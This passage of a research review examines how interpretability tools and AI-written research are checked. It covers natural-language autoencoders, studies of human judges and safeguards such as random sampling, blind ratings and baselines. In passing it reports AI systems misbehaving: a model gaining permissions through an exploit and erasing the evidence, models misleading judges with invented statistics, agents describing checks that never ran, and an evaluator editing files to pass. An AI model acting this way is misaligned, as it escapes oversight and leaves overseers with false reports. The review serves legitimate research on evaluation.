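Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, its published reports on testing new models. Bazzani and Mossing recount one investigation in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used an exploit to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. In the NLA descriptions, the cleanup appeared as an attempt to avoid detection.

Karvonen and colleagues argue in a blog post about CHIVE that their result doesn't refute this kind of use. Most of the behaviors they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes, and a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly than it represents those. Claims in system cards also tend to be about what a model believed, whereas CHIVE tests predictions about what it would do. Investigators often focus on surprising descriptions, which may be more informative than the average one.

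They also explain why the result doesn't support such use. A claim about belief often implies a prediction. A system card's claim that a model considered a shortcut legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have avoided the shortcut had it considered it illegitimate, and the tools did not improve predictions of this kind. Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations. Agents in CHIVE could not make such changes, because they could then have found the answer by experiment, so its results provide little evidence about investigations that combine an NLA with interventions.

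### The paper, the announcement and the press

Anthropic's announcement carried the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and described the method as one that "does speak for itself". The technical paper more cautiously presents NLAs as a way to generate hypotheses, and warns that a 20% score for awareness doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The announcement reported, without this warning, that NLAs indicate Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark.

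The announcement did include other important caveats. It said that NLA descriptions can be wrong, showed the invented line about the white jacket, and noted that errors about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch than errors about the text. Šekrst and Geld report that these caveats had little influence on the coverage they cite. The Japanese news site GIGAZINE wrote that the method converts AI models' thoughts into language, and the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr wrote that it reveals their actual thoughts.

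Šekrst and Geld blame the announcement for this picture and call the paper careful. That is mostly fair, but the paper's summary refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". The experiments support the weaker claim that the descriptions mention testing more often when the model is being tested. A journalist who had read only the summary could easily have written the same headline.

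## How well people judge AI explanations and AI-written research

No one can check an NLA's claims about a model's reasoning against known correct answers. Researchers therefore measure how often people accept false explanations by using other tasks, where the researchers know the right answer but the judges don't.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists would find problems planted in a dataset. A model used data from the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000. The researchers changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset, an error that can happen when someone fills in missing values carelessly. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the model with one of two popular tools, whose charts show how much each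 factor contributes to a prediction.

The false ages made the model's predictions jump at 38, but only four of the eleven participants questioned this, even when any sign of confusion counted as questioning it. One participant wasn't sure why 38 mattered so much but decided it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues on average, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

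In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the factor names rearranged so that the least important factors appeared most important. The scrambled charts lowered people's confidence in the model but had no significant effect on their confidence in the explanations, on how many voiced suspicions, or on how ready they thought the model was for use. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the score on any of the three kinds of chart meant. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

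The participants risked nothing by approving a bad model, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which both practitioners and ordinary users trusted such tools too much.

Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people a model's workings didn't make them more willing to follow its predictions overall. But too much detail could lead them to follow a mistaken prediction, apparently because the detail overloaded them.

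Persuasive arguments help people when they support the right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered 83.6% of quiz questions correctly when a chatbot argued for the right answer, compared with 75.3% on their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined how human and AI persuaders argue and found that only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading but technically true statements and no false ones. Such experiments therefore provide little evidence about curated examples, which are usually true.

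### Models trained on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

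In the reading task, 35 people hired online saw a question with two possible answers, a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and a model's answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Other readers had already determined the correct answers without a time limit. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

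Each task needed a reward that imitated human judgment. For reading, the researchers tried a model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The table shows the results before and after training:

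| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. If half of a model's outputs are wrong, and judges approve 80% of the right ones and 41% of the wrong ones, then 34% of the outputs they approve are wrong. If they instead approve 65% of the wrong ones, that share rises to 45%.

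The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. But the model's arguments became more consistent with training. Before, it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it supported wrong answers with invented statistics that looked authoritative, or with real quotations picked from the passage, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up. Its programs were also harder to read, and some faulty ones passed all of a judge's tests.

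When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models improved at the task and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the judges had limited time. The programming reward also could have been stronger, since developers can reward a program for passing every available test. Most explanations of a model's activations have no such set of tests.

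Later studies examined a related problem, sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training also makes models more sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used written instructions instead of training to give one chatbot four styles. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer on a test of common misconceptions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without such instructions. Yet the 398 people in their experiments found the more accurate version less satisfying and less trustworthy. These participants rated conversations about policy and feedback on their emails and did not check answers, so the results reflect their preferences more than their ability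 to detect inaccuracy.

### Checking 30 interpretability projects

Research reviewers usually have more than ten minutes and may have the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues compared human reviewers with an AI agent, MechEvalAgent, on 30 interpretability projects. Ten were an AI agent's attempts to replicate published work, ten were that agent's own investigations of open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm, and ten were human researchers' code repositories, including the one for ROME.

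MechEvalAgent runs a project's code, tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and fills in a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions match the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they extend to other models or inputs. Three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklist, with one person assigned to each project, and took an average of 2.2 hours per project.

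The human judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the judges had missed. In one project, an AI agent studied how GPT-2 picks a name and reported that its results strongly supported the proposed circuit, even though the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's, a slight preference for the wrong name. In another, removing the supposedly important circuit did less damage than removing random components (0.73 times as much). The human judge of that project had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

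People also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed. One judge noticed that a report presented a neuron's effect as an average over several tasks when it came from a single translation task.

There was no independent answer key, so some of the 51 extra failures may be matters of interpretation. For example, MechEvalAgent and the judges agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant. The judges rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own team's system. The comparison would have been much stronger if an outside expert had also assessed each project.

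More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false, because Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run, and the items include minor faults such as repeated code. A project with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would have an 89% chance of failing at least one. Average pass rates over the whole checklist were 75% to 76% for the AI agent's projects and 79% for the human ones, so the agent's work wasn't much worse by this measure.

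Some of the AI agents' failures are more worrying because their reports described checks that hadn't taken place, which someone reading only the report would have little chance of noticing. Chenhao Tan, one of the researchers, gives examples in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. One agent's "validation" only looked up whether a component was on a list and never ran the model. Others claimed to have validated a cause when their code did nothing that could establish one.

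MechEvalAgent agreed with the human judges on more than 80% of checklist items. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed on about 45%. These versions mostly erred by failing too many items, so their lower agreement isn't proof that polished reports fool reviewers. They were also AI evaluators, so the drop can't be applied to people who review a paper without its code. The full version was sometimes too lenient. In early runs, it occasionally edited a project's files to justify a pass, and it tended to resolve unclear cases in the project's favor.

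### Which safety proposal is better

Whether a research idea is worth pursuing is mostly a matter of judgment. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

Nobody knows which of these projects would have succeeded, so the only available standard was whether other researchers agreed. At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other discussion pair shared that preference 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion. The two pairs had separate discussions, so partners giving in to each other can't explain the increase. In 17% of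 the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. A more common measure, which requires the same second researcher to have scored both proposals, puts agreement at 83% but covers only 50 of the comparisons. The best model they tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing.

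The 77% applies only to clear cases. When a reviewer has to choose between two reasonable proposals, the figure is closer to the original 53%. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) reports similar disagreement among experts who compared 60 AI-written proposals with ones derived from published papers. Each side won 25 comparisons and ten were ties, and the experts were unanimous in at most 12% of cases.

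In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked the best two and entered them in a real selection round alongside human proposals, without telling the reviewers. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and no reviewer noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals can't establish how good AI-written research is. The better one's middling rank also came after people had selected it from 40, which the reviewers could not have known.

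### Reviewers of AI-written papers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, avoided this kind of selection by keeping all 166 papers on AI that their automated system produced. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of them. The reviewers found occasional strong work, but also narrow experiments, weak methods and problems with integrity. Two of the named reviewers also helped develop the system. The ratings are opinions, so they can't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

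Reviewers of AI-written research seem to need more than the finished paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test by Luo and colleagues on a balanced set of cases, some with hidden flaws in their methods. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for audits that also used records of the work. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains that AI reviewers can't detect an invented experiment if they have only the text describing it.

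AI reviewers can be useful when they have more material to work with. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers, which had the papers' code and could search the literature, raised significant problems more often than the human reviewers did, but more of their points were incorrect. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review for 48.6% of papers.

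### From researchers' past errors to AI-selected evidence

In the interpretability cases, researchers chose examples that suggested claims, and later tests narrowed those claims. The same thing can happen with AI-selected evidence only if an AI system favors evidence that makes its claim look good and reviewers miss what it left out.

There is direct evidence that AI systems select evidence this way. The models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to quote selectively without being asked to, and the agent that rewrote one feature's label 45 times was similarly trying to raise a score.

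The evidence about reviewers is less direct. Wen and colleagues' judges could check the model's quotations against the passage and still approved more wrong answers, but they had three minutes and no training in interpretability. Kaur and colleagues' participants worked with machine learning, but the misleading charts they saw were scrambled, whereas top-activating sentences are accurate. Bai and colleagues' judges were experts who had hours, and they probably missed real errors, but the study didn't vary how the evidence they saw was selected. The neuroscience persuasion studies suggest that expertise in a field protects people from being swayed by irrelevant detail, which is a different problem from missing evidence.

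Selected evidence will therefore probably mislead some expert reviewers, but these studies don't show how many, or whether AI selection is worse than human selection. None of them tested expert reviewers on both curated and random evidence for the same interpretability claim. The experiments on predicting unit activations from images came closest, but they compared hand-picked units with random units, not hand-picked examples of one unit with random examples of it.

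The missing experiment, on how curated examples affect reviewers' judgments, would be fairly easy to run with artificial neurons like those built to test MAIA, since their correct labels are known. Researchers could write a true and a false label for each neuron and have an agent choose the ten examples that best support each label. Some reviewers would see those examples, and others would see a random sample of the inputs that activate the neuron. Curated examples would probably make reviewers accept more labels of both kinds. They would be harmful if they raised acceptance of false labels more than true ones, but they could help if they mainly made true labels easier to recognize.

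## Random samples, blind ratings and baselines as safeguards

Even without an experiment on how curated examples affect reviewers, researchers can choose and report examples in ways that make mistakes easier to spot. Leavitt and Morcos called for this in 2020, and their main advice was to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. No experiment can disprove the claim that neurons selective for one feature are the "foundation" of a network, because nobody has said what a foundation is. Their prediction about switching off curve neurons is testable because it specifies which images the network will do worse on.

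Leavitt and Morcos had followed this advice in an experiment. Removing a selective neuron from a trained network can't show whether the network needed selective neurons, because the rest of the network adapted to that neuron during training. So they penalized selectivity during training instead. The resulting networks largely did not need selectivity, and some performed better.

They advise people to "question their 'wow'" when looking at pictures, and to be more skeptical the more intuitive a picture feels. They also want researchers to show where an example lies in the overall distribution. For instance, researchers could note in a caption that a sentence activates a neuron more strongly than 99.9% of the dataset does.

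### A blind rating of features and neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used many of these safeguards in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. They first presented detailed evidence for four features, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as text). They called these features "cherry-picked" and then asked how interpretable the rest were.

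To find out, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each one's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum, and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn formed an interpretation and rated it on these points:

- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
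- how well the tokens that the feature makes more likely fit it (0 to 3)
- whether any of those tokens that don't fit have clearly weaker effects (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0 to 3).

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth item applies only when the third score is less than perfect. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron.

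Choosing features at random guards against presenting a lucky find as typical, but the result applies only to the features eligible for selection. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 of the 4,096 features because they were never active, and another 292 because they were extremely rare and behaved oddly. Almost none of these rare features seemed interpretable. The exclusions are reasonable, and the paper reports them, but the median of 12 describes only the remaining 89% of features.

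Sampling the whole activation range exposes features that respond to something else when they are weakly active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens and 81% of the tokens that activate the Arabic feature. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active, so a list of top examples would have shown only the cleanest cases. Most activations are usually weak, so an average over equal intervals of the activation range gives the strong ones too much weight. Researchers can instead divide the active cases into equal-sized groups, known as quantiles. The labeling agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne describe in *automating interpretability with agents 2* looks at quantile samples as well as top examples.

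Blinding keeps raters from favoring the method they hope will win, which is why the annotators in the BERT study didn't know which sentences were top-activating. It can fail if raters can tell the methods apart in some other way, for example because neurons are active on far more text than features. It also doesn't make a single rater's judgment reliable. Jermyn had helped write the rubric, and nobody else scored the same intervals.

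Blinding also doesn't prevent circular analysis. Jermyn formed each interpretation from all of the intervals and then judged how well those same intervals fitted it. The neurons act as a control for this, because Jermyn was equally free to invent interpretations for them and usually found none. That freedom therefore can't explain the high scores for features.

### Labels and predictions fixed before the test

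An automated version of the test by Bricken and colleagues avoided the circularity. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from some examples, then used the explanation to predict activations on 540 new tokens. Half of the new examples came from across the feature's activation range, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. Claude predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons.

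A held-out test still misses errors that affect both sets of examples in the same way, as the baking neuron showed. A prediction about a different kind of data is harder to get right by accident. Bricken and colleagues therefore also asked Claude to predict, from the same explanations, which tokens each feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output, so this result is evidence that the features reflect something the model uses.

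Outsiders can rely on such predictions only if they know when the researchers made them. Casper published his ten predictions about Anthropic's autoencoder paper before it appeared. Before running a test, researchers could likewise post their labels, the rule for drawing the test sample and the score that would count as failure. This would stop them from adjusting the label or the passing score to suit the result, but they could still choose a prediction that was almost certain to succeed. For example, a prediction that some neurons will respond to curves is weak evidence even if it was registered a year in advance.

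### Random baselines

A random baseline shows how well a meaningless component would do on the same test. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models represent stories, compares the effect of removing chosen components with the average effect of removing ten random sets of the same size. The paper calls this comparison "recommended and common practice". Without it, researchers might credit the chosen components with damage that removing any set of that size would cause.

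An average over ten random sets can still mislead. If the chosen set were no more important than a random one, removing it would still do more damage than removing any of the ten random sets one time in 11. With 99 random sets, this would happen one time in 100. Random sets may also be too easy to beat if many of their components are inactive on the test sentences, since removing inactive components changes nothing. A fairer baseline would use components about as active as the chosen ones.

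The right baseline depends on the claim. Researchers who claim that a feature reflects what a model has learned should compare the model with a random network, since Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on random networks can get similar interpretability scores. If the claim is that a tool helps investigators, the baseline should be investigators who don't have the tool.

### Publishing every attempt

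Bricken and colleagues put all the features from 90 autoencoders online, with an option to sort them at random, and invited readers to repeat the rating on their own samples. This makes it much harder to hide failures among the finished results. But it doesn't reveal experiments that a team abandoned earlier, and a reader can see very little of such a large collection in an hour.

Karvonen and colleagues published 20 randomly selected CHIVE investigations beside four hand-picked ones, so readers can see how the system usually performs as well as what it can do. They warn that its explanations are often compelling but that many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A small random sample is easier to read than a large one and can reveal a common problem, but it cannot rule out a rarer one. If a reader checked all 20 cases and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as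 14%, at 95% confidence.

Another random sample might also give different results. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in one interpretability score on a small model, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Researchers who recommend particular features should therefore repeat the test on several samples and report how much the scores change.

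Nobody seems to have published a count of how many interpretability papers report random samples. The closest survey is in *Position*, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026). They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI models, which appeared at three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate. The percentages are also based on what papers claimed to do, which could include very weak tests.

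Moshkovitz and colleagues separately surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Nearly a quarter had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not checked, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

### One feature in five reports

A hypothetical feature shows how much the form of a report can matter. Suppose a dataset has a million passages, of which 12,000 are about legal contracts. A feature labeled "contracts" is active on 10,000 passages:

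| Activation | Passages | About contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 100% |
| Medium | 1,500 | 60% |
| Weak | 8,000 | 20% |

The label fits all of the 20 strongest examples but only 3,000 of the 10,000 active passages, or 30%. Researchers could describe this feature accurately in at least five ways:

| What the report shows | Typical result | What a reader would probably believe |
|---|---|---|
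| The 20 top-activating passages | 20 of 20 fit | The feature detects contracts |
| Ten passages from each level | 10, 6 and 2 fit | It detects contracts when it is strongly active |
| 20 random active passages | 6 of 20 fit | The label is mostly wrong |
| The same 20 mixed with 20 random inactive passages and rated blind | 6 of 20 and 0 of 20 fit | The label is incomplete but has some basis |
| 20 random passages about contracts | 5 of 20 activate the feature | It misses most contracts |

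The random sample of active passages corrects the impression that the top examples give, but on its own it makes the feature look less specific to contracts than it is. Only 0.9% of the inactive passages are about contracts, and such passages are 33 times as common among the active ones. Readers need the inactive passages to see this, and the last row to see how many passages about contracts the feature misses.

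The samples in the table are too small for precise estimates. A result of 6 in 20 is compatible with a true share from about 15% to 52%, while 60 in 200 would narrow the range to between 24% and 37%. The second report should also give the number of passages at each level, because a reader who averaged its three results without those numbers would get 60%, twice the true share.

Which figure matters most depends on the intended use. If a company used only strong activations to find contracts, every passage it flagged would be a contract, but it would find only 500 of the 12,000 contracts. A researcher might notice that most of the active passages are formal documents and change the label, but the new label would then need to be tested on a new sample.

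### Rating labels across a whole dataset

Random samples work poorly for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none of them. Oikarinen and colleagues got around this with importance sampling in their study of neuron labels, first published in 2025 and later renamed *Beyond Top Activations*. This is the weighting that made their study affordable:

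weight of an image = chance of drawing it at random ÷ chance of drawing it in this study

Suppose half of the draws go to the 50 images with the concept. Each then has a 1% chance of being selected per draw, compared with 0.002% in a uniform random draw, so it gets a weight of 0.002% / 1% = 0.002. The 90 draws would include about 45 such images, which count as 45 × 0.002 = 0.09 images. That is 0.1% of 90, the concept's true share of the dataset.

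The researchers didn't know in advance which images contained each concept, so they used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to guess. This reduced the number of images they needed by a factor of about 30, and a better way of combining the raters' answers cut the number of ratings by another factor of 5. Together, these changes brought the cost of checking the labels down to $720, or $0.72 per label. That is about as much as having the MAIA agent write a label, which cost between $0.65 and $1.16.

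One study compared methods of labeling neurons. It first scored eight methods using SigLIP alone, then applied five of the best to 100 random neurons in each of two image networks. Raters saw a label and 15 images and marked the images that fit the label, so they could not favor a particular method. Linear Explanations came first, with an average correlation of 0.19 between its labels and the neurons' activations. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.16, and the other three, including MAIA, scored about 0.12.

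The researchers think Linear Explanations scored highest because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain a neuron's whole activation range. They suspect that MAIA's labels were often too specific because it focuses on the strongest activations. But even Linear Explanations' correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in activation, so its labels were still poor descriptions of what the neurons do.

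The ranking may favor Linear Explanations because the version tested learned its labels from SigLIP's outputs, and the researchers also used SigLIP to estimate how likely a concept was to be present before they took the ratings into account. If two raters both say that a concept is present, and each is wrong 13% of the time, the probability that they are right is 31% when the starting estimate is 1%, but 98% when SigLIP raises that estimate to 50%. When the researchers instead used a starting estimate of 1% for every image, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, though by a smaller margin, but the order of the other methods changed, so its first place is more credible than the rest of the ranking.

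In the 2026 version, Oikarinen and three colleagues doubled the number of images per neuron, used three raters instead of two, and assumed that raters make more mistakes. Linear Explanations again performed best. The study cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 without the new methods.

### Costs and objections

Random samples are often dull and sometimes impossible to interpret. Many of a feature's weak activations fall on punctuation or fragments of words, and a newcomer learns less from a page of these than from one clear example. Papers can still open with a hand-picked example if the caption labels it as hand-picked, and include a random sample beside it or in an appendix.

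Weak activations may also matter less. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations affect the output more, which is easy to justify in their one-layer model but less certain in larger ones. Suppose the contract feature's activations average 9, 5 and 1 at the three levels. Contracts would then account for 53% of its total activation but only 30% of the passages that activate it. Researchers who think the 53% figure is fairer can report both.

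A more serious objection is that strict rules could slow exploration. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the argument that quick, informal work on new methods produces useful feedback, and that in deep learning the methods came before the theory. They reply that improving predictions gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, which research on explanations lacks. They also say they aim their criticism mainly at methods presented as useful to people, and much less at basic research on how networks work.

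The safeguards leave plenty of room for exploration. Researchers can look through thousands of features in any order, follow hunches and discard most of them. The safeguards apply only when they publish a general claim, which should rest on new data and come with a rough count of how many ideas failed.

Any score can also become a target, as it did for the agent that rewrote one label 45 times. Random samples don't prevent this. A researcher could get a perfect score on random passages that activate the contract feature by labeling it "text", which fits all of them. Testing the label on inactive passages would reveal the problem, because "text" fits those too. Bricken and colleagues' rubric also gives points for specificity. Other ways of gaming a score are harder to anticipate, which is a good reason to have someone outside the team choose the final test after the researchers have fixed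 their labels.
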